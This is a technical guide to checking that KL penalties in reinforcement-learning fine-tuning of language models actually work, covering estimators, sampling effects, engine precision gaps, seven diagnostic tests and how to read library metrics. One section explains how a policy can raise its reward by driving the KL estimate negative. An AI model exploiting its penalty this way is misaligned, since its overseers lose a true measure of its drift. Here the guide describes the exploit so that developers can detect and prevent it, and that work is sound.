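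Sampling at a temperature T divides the model's logits by T before converting them to probabilities. At T = 0.7, two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.88 and 0.12. If the software divides the policy's logits by T but not the reference's, two identical models have a measured KL of 0.022 nats at that position, or 22 nats over 1,000 similar tokens. When the penalty is part of the reward, a positive offset like this also penalises longer answers, and a negative one rewards them.

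Top-p sampling raises the same problem. It keeps only the most probable tokens, enough to reach a total probability of at least, say, 0.9, and rescales them to add up to 1. This can add as much as 0.105 to the log-probability of every sampled token. NVIDIA's NeMo RL filters the policy's log-probabilities for the reward part of the loss but computes the reference's without filtering, so it uses a second, unfiltered set of policy log-probabilities for the KL. The policy and reference log-probabilities are then comparable, but the samples still come from the filtered distribution, so the average KL over them can still be wrong.

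Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same input can give different log-probabilities on each pass. TRL's `disable_dropout` setting prevents this, but it is False by default. Many recent language models have no dropout, although their LoRA adapters may.

Numerical precision matters most in the final layer, which produces the raw outputs. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32, so rounding a raw output of about 20 can change it by 0.06 and the token's odds by 6%. TRL can compute the final layer in 32-bit precision for both the policy and the reference, unless the model shares that layer's weights with its input embeddings.

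### Negative KL and how a policy can exploit it

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for TRL warns about negative KL when the penalty is in the reward. Subtracting a negative number adds to the reward, so a policy can increase its reward by making the KL estimate negative. According to Hugging Face, this is often much easier to learn than the task itself. Individual k1 values are often negative in a correct run, so negative KL is a concern when the average over many samples stays below zero.

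One cause is top-k sampling, which samples only from the k most probable tokens. Suppose the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while the reference gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true KL is 0.17. With k = 1, only the first token is ever generated, and its log-ratio is −0.41. At β = 0.1, a hundred such tokens add about 4 points to the reward. The penalty term raises the reward even though the policy has moved away from the reference, because the token whose probability increased is never sampled.

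A minimum length has a similar effect, because the generator excludes the end-of-text token until the completion is long enough. If the policy gives that token a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.1, the other tokens share 0.1 under the policy and 0.9 under the reference, so each token picked in its place has a log-ratio of about −2.2. The FAQ describes the opposite case, a very low end-of-text probability under the policy, which would make the other tokens' log-ratios positive. The version quoted in the forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation* describes the direction correctly.

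The version in the thread lists a third cause, padding after a completion has ended. The policy did not generate those tokens, so it can lower their probability without changing its completions. If it gives padding half the probability that the reference does, 100 padding tokens contribute −69 nats, which adds 3.5 points of reward at β = 0.05. Putting k3 in the loss removes this bonus, but the padding still distorts the average.

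The FAQ recommends ordinary sampling with no minimum length, no top-k limit and `top_p` at 1.0. These settings don't correct a missing padding mask, and they aren't always practical. With `top_p` at 1.0, some Qwen models fail when the policy drifts and produces a token outside the vocabulary, so NVIDIA suggests 0.9999 for them. Lowering `top_p` to that value changes a log-probability by at most 0.0001.

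### The gap between the generation and training engines

The program that generates text, such as vLLM, and the one that trains the model, such as Megatron or FSDP, compute slightly different probabilities because they add numbers in different orders and computers round after each addition. In bfloat16, for example, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this gap makes training off-policy even when the weights are up to date.

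NVIDIA measures the gap with a token probability error, the average over sampled tokens of

exp( | log-probability in training − log-probability in generation | )

Perfect agreement gives 1, and an error of 1.03 means the probabilities typically differ by about 3%. NVIDIA's *Run High-Throughput Reinforcement Learning Training with End-to-End FP8 Precision* lists errors below 1.03 to 1.05 as acceptable when the run uses no correction. According to the NeMo RL guide, a steep rise past 1–2% usually indicates a problem with how the generator receives new weights.

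The guide also tracks the KL between the two programs in both directions and treats values below 0.001 per token as acceptable. The two limits roughly agree, because a constant error of 3% to 5% gives a KL of about 0.0005 to 0.001. But a single rare token can dominate the measurement. In one case, vLLM gave a token a log-probability of about −5 and Megatron gave it −15. With k3, this token contributed 9 to the KL in one direction and about 22,000 in the other.

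Lower precision widens the gap between the probabilities computed in generation and in training, but using the same low precision in both programs helps. NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 8B on math with GRPO for 4,000 steps. Validation accuracy was 61.6% with 16-bit arithmetic throughout, 58.6% with 8-bit generation and 16-bit training, and 61.3% with 8-bit arithmetic in the linear layers of both. Reweighting the samples closed the remaining difference when both programs used 8-bit arithmetic, but not when only generation did.

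Some developers remove the gap by making the two programs agree to the last bit. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes such a run with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the TorchTitan trainer. Over 100 steps, it earned more reward than a run with mismatched kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic). *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026), published on vLLM's site in August, extended the approach to a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model in the SkyRL library. IsoExec fixes every choice that affects rounding, including the order of additions, and checks that both programs follow those choices. A training step took 25% longer (1,534 seconds instead of 1,225).

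Jiang saw no meaningful gain in reward from exact agreement over 50 steps, so it is not always worthwhile. He also cites a much worse case that the company Fireworks reported from training GLM-5.2. The KL between the programs was about 0.013, clipping discarded roughly 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run with exact agreement stayed stable.

The KL in these experiments is between the generator and the trainer, not between the policy and the reference. vLLM reports that `kl_div` was always 0.0 in its exact run, the desired result for that comparison. If the KL from the reference were always 0.0 after many updates, the penalty would be inactive.

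Whether the engine gap affects the reference KL depends on which engine computes the log-probabilities. When the trainer scores the samples under both models, P and R contain the same kind of rounding, and with identical weights the log-ratios are zero even if the generator computes different probabilities. The gap then mainly affects the rollout comparison, the ratio of the trainer's probability to the generator's. It also slightly changes which samples enter the KL average, but this has little effect on the KL when the log-ratios are small. NeMo RL's optional correction for the gap accordingly reweights only the reward part of the loss, not the KL term.

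The gap between the generator and the trainer distorts the reference KL if the generator supplies the policy's log-probabilities and the trainer supplies the reference's. Over a 10,000-token completion, identical models then appear to be 10 nats apart at a gap of 0.001 nats per token, and 130 nats apart at the 0.013 that Fireworks measured. If the trainer supplies the policy's log-probabilities and a separate generation engine supplies the reference's, the average of k1 for identical models is negative instead.

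Hugging Face's *vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) describes PipelineRL, a library whose trainer uses log-probabilities from the generator, vLLM, to compute the policy ratios and the KL. Upgrading vLLM changed those log-probabilities, and the new version matched the old one only after the developers fixed how vLLM processed the log-probabilities, its default settings, how it received new weights during generation, and the precision of the final layer.

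The generator's log-probabilities also reach the trainer as plain numbers, with no gradient path to the weights being trained. They work in a penalty subtracted from the reward, but a KL loss that takes the policy's log-probabilities from the generator has no gradient.

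## Tests that show whether the penalty acts, before a full run

Running a small model through the real training code also exposes most of these faults, so a developer can find them before paying for a full run. The seven tests below go from the cheapest to the most conclusive. The cheap tests come first because quick CPU tests catch silent bugs before a change reaches expensive GPU runs, as *CI (Continuous Integration)*, the testing guide for another training framework, slime, explains.

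Framework guides document the second test, and one project's nightly checks are similar to the sixth. Tang and Munos measured gradient errors as in the fourth test, and ran the fifth and seventh on small problems with exact solutions. The first test only involves reading settings. The third follows from the definition of KL, as do the refinements to the fourth that let it detect k1 in the loss.

### 1. Print the settings the trainer uses

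Defaults, command-line overrides and wrappers can all make the trainer's settings differ from those in the configuration file. The developer should therefore build the trainer first, print the settings stored in it, and add assertions that stop the program if there is an error in the coefficient, the switch (if the library has one), the estimator, its placement, or the identity of the reference.

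The estimator and its placement need a joint check, because verl's `kl`, for example, works in the reward but not in the loss. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put k1 in the reward:

| Library | Placement | Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` | `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `use_kl_loss` left unset | `kl_estimator="k1"` |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` | `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

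They add that a fourth library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL loss term, so a KL coefficient copied into its config may have no effect.

The developer can record the path and checksum of the reference model's weights, and assert that the reference and the policy are separate objects and that `sync_ref_model` is off. With LoRA there may be no second object, so the developer should record which adapter is active during the reference pass.

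This test catches a zero default, a missing switch, a dropped setting and a bad pairing of estimator and placement. It can't show that the code follows the settings. According to a pull request to verl, every estimator option ending in a plus sign used to crash on the first training step that computed the KL, and none had ever worked end to end. In an affected version, a run set to `k3+` that trained without an error can't have computed the KL.

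### 2. Compare two identical models

The developer loads the same weights as policy and reference, scores one batch with the trainer's code, and compares the log-probabilities token by token. Every log-ratio should be zero. The largest absolute log-ratio is a better measure than the mean, where positive and negative errors can cancel.

Most runs start with identical models, so the first step often provides this test without extra work. vLLM's *Debugging*, a guide to the vime training framework, says to check that the two models' log-probabilities are exactly equal at that step, as does a guide from RedAI Infra. If they differ slightly, the usual cause according to the vLLM guide is GPU routines that don't give the same result every time, and it suggests forcing a particular attention routine.

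A comparison between the generator and the trainer needs some tolerance when they are different programs. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls* gives about 0.00003 as an acceptable KL between the probabilities computed by vLLM and PyTorch. RayenTian's *chore* (2025) lowered the limit for a similar comparison in the tests for NVIDIA's NeMo RL from 1.05 to 0.001. The old limit may have come from the token probability error, for which 1 means perfect agreement. As a limit on KL per token, 1.05 would have missed almost any fault. When one program scores both the policy and the reference, the KL should be exactly zero.

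vLLM also tells users to check that the log-probabilities themselves are small in size. This catches a fault that the comparison can't: if both models read the text in the wrong chat template, their scores agree, but both give the text a low probability. For an instruction-tuned model, vLLM treats 0.8 nats per token (a typical probability of about 45%) as a possible sign of this.

The test catches differences in template, attention mask, dropout or temperature between the two models. It also catches a base model used as the reference in place of the fine-tuned one, as long as the policy starts from the fine-tuned weights. It misses a reference that is actually the policy itself. It also misses the k1 estimator used in the loss, because the KL value is still correct, and padding tokens counted in the KL, because their log-ratios are zero while the two models' weights are equal.

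### 3. Move the policy and check that the reference stays put

A developer can check whether a KL of zero is correct or a fault by adding a little random noise to the policy's trainable weights and scoring the same batch before and after. The policy's log-probabilities should change, the reference's should stay exactly the same, and the KL should become positive. If the KL stays at zero, either the reference and the policy are the same model, or an adapter is still on during the reference pass.

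A positive KL doesn't show that the reference is fixed, so the reference's log-probabilities need checking too. If the reference shares only some of the policy's trained layers, the KL will be positive but too small, and the reference's log-probabilities will have changed.

A correct trainer can fail this test for two reasons. First, LoRA's B matrix starts at zero, so noise scaled to the size of each matrix leaves B at zero and the policy unchanged. Noise of a fixed size avoids this. Second, if the text in the batch was sampled before the noise was added, it comes from the reference, and the average of k1 over it estimates −KL(reference || policy), which is negative. In the yes-or-no example, where the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the reference gives it 0.5, this average is −0.22. Sampling new text from the noisy policy avoids this problem, as does computing the KL over the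 whole vocabulary at each position.

When the noise is small, doubling it should roughly quadruple the KL. If part of the KL doesn't grow, the two models probably receive different inputs.

This test does not check the gradient or the coefficient. It also passes when the reference is fixed but wrong, an error that the second test catches.

### 4. Compare gradients with the penalty on and off

The developer computes the gradient of the loss twice, once at the real settings and once at β = 0. The difference between the two gradients is the penalty's contribution. Both computations must use the same samples, which vime can save as a batch and reload. Gradient clipping, dropout and division by the reward's standard deviation should all be off, because each can also change the difference.

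The comparison has to use the noisy policy from the third test. When the models are identical, as they are at the start of training, k1 in the reward and k2 or k3 in the loss all contribute zero, because every log-ratio is zero. But k1 in the loss contributes β · ∇log π for each sample, which is rarely zero in a single batch. A test at that point would therefore fail the working penalties and pass the inactive one.

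Adding noise to the policy only partly solves this problem, because k1 in the loss still changes the gradient. In the yes-or-no example, each sampled "yes" contributes 0.2 and each "no" contributes −0.8, which average to zero over the policy's samples. But a batch of four samples has a 41% chance of containing only "yes", and the measured gradient is then 0.2, close to the correct 0.222. A developer who checked only that the gradient changed, or even that it had the right sign in one small batch, could wrongly conclude that the penalty worked.

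One test is to replace the reference with another model while keeping the samples and the policy fixed. The penalty's gradient should change. With the k1 estimator in the loss, it stays exactly the same, because that gradient doesn't depend on the reference. A single batch is enough for this test.

The other is to compare the penalty's gradient with the exact gradient of the KL. If completions are only one token long, the software can compute the exact KL by summing over the vocabulary. The useful number is

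(measured gradient · exact gradient) / (exact gradient · exact gradient)

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. At β = 1 this ratio averages 1 for k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss. In the yes-or-no example it averages 1.35 for k3 in the loss, 0 for k1 in the loss and −0.35 for k3 in the reward. With 1,000 samples, the measured gradient for k1 in the loss is typically within about 0.013 of zero, so it can no longer pass for 0.222.

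Tang and Munos made a similar comparison with 100 possible outcomes. As they took more samples, the error of the correct gradient kept shrinking, while the errors for k1 and k3 in the loss levelled off. A developer who is unsure whether a poor match is noise or a bug can repeat the test with more samples and see whether the error keeps shrinking.

Testing whether the gradient accounts for later tokens requires completions longer than one token. Shah and colleagues used a model of short binary sequences, in which the probability of a 1 depends on how many 1s came before. Its exact gradient is easy to compute because ten positions give only 1,024 possible sequences. They compared k1 and k3 in both placements over 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each, and only k1 in the reward had no systematic error.

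### 5. Remove the task reward and train

If every completion earns a reward of zero, the penalty is the only training signal. Training from the noisy policy should then move it back toward the reference, and the KL should fall. The developer should measure this KL against a separate copy of the intended reference, loaded from disk. If the trainer is using the wrong model as its reference, the KL it reports may fall while the policy moves away from the intended one.

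Tang and Munos ran this test on a problem with 100 outcomes. They drew the reference policy's logits at random and added noise to get the trained policy's, so the KL between the two started at about half a nat. They estimated the gradient from four samples at each step and repeated every experiment 100 times. The KL fell as expected with the correct gradient, fell more slowly with k3 in the loss, and rose with k1 in the loss. The rise probably happened because k1's gradient averages zero, but the noise in each estimate still moves the weights at random.

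At β = 0 the weights shouldn't change if weight decay is off, so a run at zero is a useful control. The test itself needs β above zero and the same number of gradient steps per batch as the real run. When Shah and colleagues took several steps per batch, k1 in the reward remained stable, but k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward were less stable than on fresh samples.

Any filter that discards prompts whose answers all earned the same reward has to be off, or no data will remain. The starting noise should not be too small, because k3 in the reward has almost no effect when the policy is close to the reference. If the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and the reference gives it 0.5, the gradient from k3 is −0.0003, compared with 0.05 from the correct penalty.

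Advantage normalisation complicates the test when the penalty is in the reward. The test removes the task reward, so only the penalty varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β. Normalising over the whole batch usually prevents this, but it doesn't here because the task reward doesn't vary for any prompt. The KL then falls at a rate that hardly depends on β, and it stops falling near the reference because normalisation scales even tiny differences up into full-sized updates.

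The constant that prevents division by zero determines when this ends. Lambert's example code in *Lecture 4* sets it to 0.0001 for GRPO's groups and 0.00000001 for PPO's batches. At β = 0.001, GRPO's constant halves the advantages when the log-ratios within a group have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. PPO's constant has no visible effect until the standard deviation is ten thousand times smaller. Turning the division off is simplest for this test, and TRL's GRPO trainer allows that with `scale_rewards=False`. If the penalty is in the loss, the advantages are all zero and the problem doesn't arise, although Lambert warns that code without the constant produces invalid numbers when a group's rewards are equal.

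Optimisers such as Adam cause a similar problem, because they rescale each weight's gradient by its recent size. When the gradient comes only from the penalty, β = 0.001 and β = 1 produce nearly the same steps. The fifth test therefore shows that the penalty pulls in the right direction, but not that it is strong enough to compete with a reward.

This pseudocode covers tests 3 to 5. `loss` stands for everything from scoring the samples to the number the optimiser minimises. `exact_kl` sums over the vocabulary at each position and shares no code with the trainer.

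```python
truth = load(INTENDED_REFERENCE)            # separate copy from disk

# Test 3: move the policy
before = trainer.ref_logprobs(batch)
for w in trainable_weights(policy):
    w += 0.001 * random_normal(w.shape)     # fixed size, so LoRA's B moves
assert equal(trainer.ref_logprobs(batch), before)
assert exact_kl(policy, trainer.ref, batch) > tolerance

# Test 4: the penalty's own gradient, one-token completions
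samples = generate(policy, max_new_tokens=1, n=4096)
def penalty_grad(ref):
    return (grad(loss(samples, ref, beta=1.0))
            - grad(loss(samples, ref, beta=0.0)))
g = penalty_grad(trainer.ref)
exact = grad(exact_kl(policy, truth, samples))
assert norm(g - penalty_grad(other_model)) > tolerance
assert 0.5 < dot(g, exact) / dot(exact, exact) < 2.0

# Test 5: train on the penalty alone
start = exact_kl(policy, truth, generate(policy))
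trainer.train(reward=0.0, beta=1.0, steps=100,
              scale_rewards=False, weight_decay=0.0)
assert exact_kl(policy, truth, generate(policy)) < 0.5 * start
```

The noise size and the limits are starting points and will need adjusting for each model. The fourth test sets β to 1 to keep rounding errors from hiding the difference, so it doesn't check the configured coefficient. The developer should repeat the test once with the configured value to check that the difference shrinks in proportion to β and isn't zero.

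### 6. Run three short, matched runs

The sixth test restores the task reward and trains three times from the reference policy, once with β = 0, once with the real configuration, and once with a much larger β. Everything else stays the same, including the random seed and the order of the prompts. The KL should rise most with β = 0 and least with the largest β.

The large coefficient should depend on the scale of the reward. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1 and the reference answers a prompt correctly one time in five. The optimal policy's KL from the reference is then:

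| β | KL at the optimum (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.61 |
| 0.1 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.001 |

Raising the penalty coefficient β from 0.001 to 0.1 hardly changes the optimum. Runs at the two values may still differ, because a β of 0.1 also restrains drift unrelated to the reward. At β = 10, a working penalty should keep the policy almost where it started.

If the large-β run has the same KL curve as the run at zero, the penalty is inactive. If the large-β curve differs from the curve at zero but the real configuration's curve doesn't, the code works and the chosen β is too small to matter, at least over a run of this length. The developer may want that. If KL grows faster in the large-β run than in the others, this suggests noise from using k1 in the loss, a penalty with the wrong sign, or the wrong reference policy.

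Hugging Face's TRL library logs the KL only when `beta` isn't zero, so the control run needs its own measurement. Setting `beta` to a tiny value such as 0.000000001 also works, because TRL then loads the reference and logs the KL, but the penalty has practically no effect. Any controller that adjusts β towards a target KL has to be off, because it would bring the curves closer together. If the curves are close, the developer should repeat the test with a few more seeds.

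When Shah and colleagues tested k1 in the loss, they included a run at β = 0. The Qwen run that remained stable at β = 0.05 performed much like the run at β = 0, as in the earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues. Neither experiment shows how short a test run can be. Shah and colleagues compared estimators over 150 to 250 steps, and a test with a much larger β should need fewer.

verl-omni's *CI/CD Layers* describes a related practice. Every night, the project's tests are meant to train a model for a short time with a fixed seed and compare the loss, reward, KL and other measurements with values that people have reviewed. The current test trains an image model for 20 steps. This would detect a code change that switched the penalty off. But if the penalty was already inactive when the developers recorded the reviewed values, the comparison would keep passing, whereas runs at different coefficients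 would reveal it.

### 7. Train on a problem with a known answer

The last test needs little computing power, but the developer has to get a toy model running in the real trainer. It is the only test here that checks whether the reward and the penalty together produce the right policy.

Tang and Munos used the same 100 outcomes as before, gave each a random reward, started the policy at the reference, and measured its distance from the known optimum, π\*. The distance fell with the correct gradient but not with k1 or k3 in the loss. The k3 runs converged instead to the optimum for a forward KL penalty. The runs with the correct gradient stopped a little short of π\*, but came closer with 16 or 64 samples per step than with 4. A small remaining gap may therefore mean that the batches are too small or the learning rate is too high.

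Two smaller problems are enough to tell the common faults apart. The first is the three-answer example from the second section, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1. The second problem has a vocabulary of two tokens, "continue" and "stop". The reference stops with probability 0.1 at every position, and each token, including the final "stop", reduces the reward by one point.

The second problem also has a simple optimum. The reference policy writes a completion of n tokens with probability 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.1, and when β is 1, the reward multiplies this by e⁻ⁿ. Each extra token therefore multiplies a completion's weight by 0.9/e ≈ 0.33, so the best policy continues with probability 0.33 and stops with probability 0.67.

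With the faulty versions, training settles at a different probability of stopping, s. Continuing adds another 1/s tokens on average. With k2 for each token in the loss, training settles where the log-odds of stopping have risen by 1/s, at s = 0.48. With k3, it settles where 1 − s = s − 0.1, at s = 0.55.

| Penalty | Bare, reasoned and worked answers | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, with later penalties credited | 0.40, 0.39, 0.21 | 0.67 |
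| k2 in the loss, token by token | 0.40, 0.39, 0.21 | 0.48 |
| k3 in the loss, token by token | 0.33, 0.22, 0.44 | 0.55 |
| k3 in the reward | 0, 0.57, 0.43 | 1 |
| k1 in the loss, or no penalty | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

The second row shows why a developer needs both problems. Token-level k2 leads to the right answer when each completion is a single choice, but with longer completions the policy stops too rarely. The table's values apply when the loss sums all tokens with equal weight and doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation.

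A toy problem can also expose faults outside the penalty. In one check of TRL, the reward was minus the length of the completion, so without a penalty the best policy stops immediately, but the run didn't converge. *defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in trl* traces the failure to a difference in numerical precision between the trainer and the generator.

### Which test catches which fault

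The table assumes that in tests 4 to 6 the developer measures the KL against a separate copy of the intended reference, and that test 7 uses the real trainer's loss and KL settings. "Maybe" means the result depends on the size of the fault or on how the library handles it. For example, TRL and verl don't load a reference when the penalty is off, so tests 2 and 3 would have nothing to compare. Another library might load one anyway.

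| Fault | 1. Settings | 2. Identical models | 3. Noise | 4. Gradients | 5. No reward | 6. Matched runs | 7. Toy problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient is zero or switch is off | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| k1 in the loss | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| k3 in the reward | Yes | No | No | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Reference is the policy, or its adapter is on | Maybe | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
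| Reference is the base model, not the fine-tuned one | Maybe | Yes | No | Maybe | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models read different templates or use different temperatures | No | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | No |
| Padding counts towards the KL | No | No | No | No | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Gradient ignores later tokens | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| β is far too small for the reward | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
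| Reference moves every 512 steps | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |

A developer with little time can run the first three tests and the reference swap from the fourth. These need no training and catch most of the faults that leave the penalty completely inactive. The sixth test is the most useful addition, because only it shows whether the chosen β matters.

A restart can introduce a new fault after all seven tests have passed. When the second test is repeated after a restart, the KL should be about the same as before. A KL of zero is now a failure, because it means that the checkpoint has become the reference.

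## Reading the logs of a run and auditing a finished model

Once the full run has started, a developer mostly sees the penalty as a curve labelled "KL". Training libraries use that label for several quantities, some of which don't involve the reference policy. A curve that does measure KL divergence from the reference policy shows only how far the policy has moved from it. To judge whether the penalty affected that distance, the developer also needs the coefficient, the reward and the loss.

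### Which two models a metric compares

The relevant metric is the KL between the policy and the reference. Most libraries also log the KL between the policy and the rollout policy, often as "approximate KL" or "PPO KL". In RLinf's *Training Metrics*, for example, `train/actor/approx_kl` is the KL between the old and new policies. Twinkle, another training toolkit, also uses the old log-probabilities to compute its `train/approx_kl`. Other metrics compare the generation engine with the training engine.

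The verl names in this table come from verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a guide in Chinese to its settings and metrics.

| Library | Metric | Models compared | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, GRPO | `kl` | Policy and reference | Measured KL |
| TRL, PPO | `objective/kl` | Policy and reference | Measured KL |
| TRL, old PPO trainer | `ppo/mean_non_score_reward` | Policy and reference | Penalty with its sign reversed |
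| verl | `actor/kl_loss` | Policy and reference | Measured KL, for a penalty in the loss |
| verl | `actor/reward_kl_penalty` | Policy and reference | Measured KL, for a penalty in the reward |
| verl | `actor/kl_coef`, `actor/reward_kl_penalty_coeff` | None | Coefficient |
| verl | `actor/ppo_kl` | Policy and rollout policy | Measured KL |
| verl | `rollout_corr/kl`, `rollout_corr/k3_kl` | Generation and training engines | Measured KL |
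| NeMo RL | `kl_penalty` | Policy and reference | KL term; the guide doesn't specify whether it includes β |
| NeMo RL | `gen_kl_error`, `policy_kl_error`, `js_divergence_error` | Generation and training engines | Measured divergence |

OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* lists "KL" among the logged metrics but doesn't give the metric's exact name or the two models it compares, so a developer has to look these up in the code. The guide does explain that a coefficient of 0 disables the reference model, which means that any KL logged in such a run must be between two other models.

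A developer who mistakes verl's `actor/ppo_kl` for `actor/kl_loss` can misjudge how far the policy is from the reference, because `actor/ppo_kl` compares the policy with the rollout policy instead. If a run takes one gradient step per batch, those two policies still have the same weights when they are compared, so `actor/ppo_kl` is zero and the developer might look for a fault in a reference that works. If a run takes several steps per batch, `actor/ppo_kl` can stay small while the policy drifts far from the reference, because the rollout policy is updated for each new batch.

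Libraries also use the word "penalty" for different quantities, so the name alone is not a reliable guide. verl's `actor/reward_kl_penalty` is the average KL before multiplication by the coefficient. TRL's old `ppo/mean_non_score_reward` is normally negative because Hugging Face reversed its sign. PyTorch offers a KL-penalty version of PPO in which β multiplies the KL between the old and new policies, so a positive β there doesn't show that the run has a penalty to a reference policy. To check whether NeMo RL's `kl_penalty` includes β, a developer can take a batch from after the first update and compute the metric on that same batch with two values of β. If doubling β doubles the metric, the metric includes β.

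Units also differ. TRL's `kl` for GRPO is an average per token, so a value of 0.01 with completions of 1,000 tokens means about 10 nats per completion. In verl, `actor/kl_loss` also depends on the estimator. With the `abs` option described in verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, it is an average absolute log-ratio, which is larger than the KL.

A missing metric can also indicate that a KL penalty is off. The GRPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL logs `kl` only if `beta` isn't zero, and verl logs `actor/kl_loss` only if `use_kl_loss` is True. verl also logs `timing_s/ref`, the number of seconds the reference model took to score the batch. If that metric is absent, the reference model probably never ran.

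### Why a KL curve doesn't prove restraint

Other libraries keep logging the KL when the penalty is off. In the public log of the OLMo-2-7B run mentioned earlier, which Lambert uses in his course, the KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated while β was 0.

A working penalty could have produced the same curve. The KL would rise while each change to the policy increased the reward by more than it increased the penalty, then level off. Without a penalty, the KL can level off because the updates shrink. Once all the sampled answers to a prompt are correct, their advantages are zero, and a falling learning rate shrinks the remaining updates. If the configuration had listed β = 0.05, most people looking at the OLMo plot would probably have attributed the leveling off to the penalty. Only a matched run at a different β, as in the sixth test of the previous section, can distinguish the two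 explanations.

### What a loss near zero reveals

The loss can show whether the KL term is in the objective that the optimiser minimises. In GRPO with one gradient step per batch, the reported loss equals β times the KL because the advantages in a group cancel. The reward still trains the policy because TRL multiplies each advantage by the token's probability divided by a copy of itself that the software treats as a constant. This ratio equals 1, but its gradient is not zero. With two completions whose advantages are 1 and −1, the reward part of the loss is −(1 − 1)/2 = 0, but the update still makes the first completion more likely and the second less likely.

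In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user trained a model with TRL 0.14.0 and a LoRA adapter to write hints for a database's query planner, using 961 prompts. One reward function checked the format and another scored the resulting query plan. The script didn't set `beta`, so it defaulted to 0.04. All 48 log lines showed a loss of 0.0, although the gradient norm was between 0.066 and 0.125 and the KL was between 0.0004 and 0.0006. The average training loss in the final line was 0.00002167.

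The reply quoted earlier used only the last logged KL and came within 2% of this loss. The average of all 48 values is 0.000542, and multiplying it by 0.04 gives 0.00002169, which is within 0.1% of the loss. Dividing the loss by the average KL gives 0.04, so a reader can recover the coefficient from the log even though it doesn't appear in the script.

The individual lines probably show 0.0 because of rounding. At four decimal places, 0.00002 rounds to 0.0, and with β = 0.04 the loss shows as 0.0 until the KL exceeds 0.00125. Developers using this check should therefore log the loss at full precision. The check also requires every completion to have equal weight, which is no longer TRL's default. verl avoids the problem by logging the reward part separately as `actor/pg_loss`.

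If the loss matches β times the KL, the KL term is in the loss, but its gradient may still be incorrect. The two numbers would also match if the loss used k1, whose gradient is incorrect there.

The reply also told the user that the model was definitely being trained, because the gradients weren't zero. The weights did change, but the average reward was 1.72 over the first ten log lines and 1.71 over the last ten, so there is no sign of improvement. The KL reached 0.0004 within the first five steps and then hardly grew. Much of it may be rounding error from the 16-bit arithmetic rather than real movement of the policy.

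### What different KL curves suggest

The table assumes that the metric compares the policy with the reference.

| Curve | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero after the first update | The reference shares the policy's weights, or an adapter stays on | Add noise to the policy and score a batch again under both models |
| Low and flat | Small learning rate, equal rewards, a strong penalty or a moving reference | Reward, gradient norm and a short run at β = 0 |
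| Negative on average | Restricted sampling, padding or too few samples | Standard error, then sampling settings and masks |
| Steadily rising | Ordinary learning, longer completions, or a weak or inactive penalty | KL per token, and the penalty compared with the gain in reward |
| Spiking | A few extreme tokens, a faulty weight transfer or a collapse | The tokens with the largest log-ratios |

A flat KL curve has the most possible explanations. walkinglabs' *B.4 Training Metrics Glossary* suggests that a KL near zero for a long time may mean the model isn't learning new behaviour, but a very large β gives the same curve. TRL's `frac_reward_zero_std` can help narrow down the cause. It is the fraction of samples from groups in which every completion earned the same reward. If it is close to 1, the reward supplies almost no gradient, regardless of the penalty.

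A negative average k1 counts as a fault only if sampling noise is unlikely to explain it. An average of −0.3 nats per completion is consistent with zero if the standard error is 0.4, but not if it is 0.05. k2 and k3 are never negative, so if a run logs only those, the developer should compute k1 from a saved batch.

When the KL per completion rises steadily, the completions may just be getting longer. At a constant 0.01 nats per token, a completion that grows from 500 to 2,000 tokens raises the KL from 5 to 20 nats. If the KL per token is also rising, the policy is moving away from the reference. Lambert notes that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

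A single token can cause a spike in k3. In a batch of 100,000 tokens where k3 normally averages 0.001 per token, if one token has a log-ratio of −10, its k3 is about 22,000, which adds 0.22 to the average. The average of k1 changes by only −0.0001. A spike in k3 with no matching change in k1 points to a few extreme tokens, while a large rise in both suggests that the policy has changed more broadly. Twinkle has an option that tracks the highest-KL tokens at each step. It measures them against the rollout policy, but the same list measured against the reference would help a developer find the tokens behind a spike. The engine metrics at that step are also worth checking, because according to NVIDIA, spikes in its token probability error can indicate a bug in the generator or in how it receives new weights.

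Instability isn't good evidence that the penalty is off. In the April 2025 logbook of Hugging Face's *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1* (2025), runs with β = 0 were "surprisingly more stable" than runs with a positive β, which seemed to need periodic updates of "the policy", presumably the reference policy. The entry doesn't give a reason, but one possibility is k3's very large gradient on tokens to which the policy now gives almost no probability.

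### Alarms that compare the penalty with the reward

Multiplying the logged KL per completion by β gives the penalty in the same units as the reward, as in the earlier check on the choice of β. In the forum run, completions averaged about 240 tokens, so the KL was about 0.13 nats per completion and the weighted penalty was about 0.005. GRPO rescales rewards so that a typical advantage is about 1. The penalty was therefore in the loss, but at roughly 0.5% of the reward signal it could hardly have restrained the policy.

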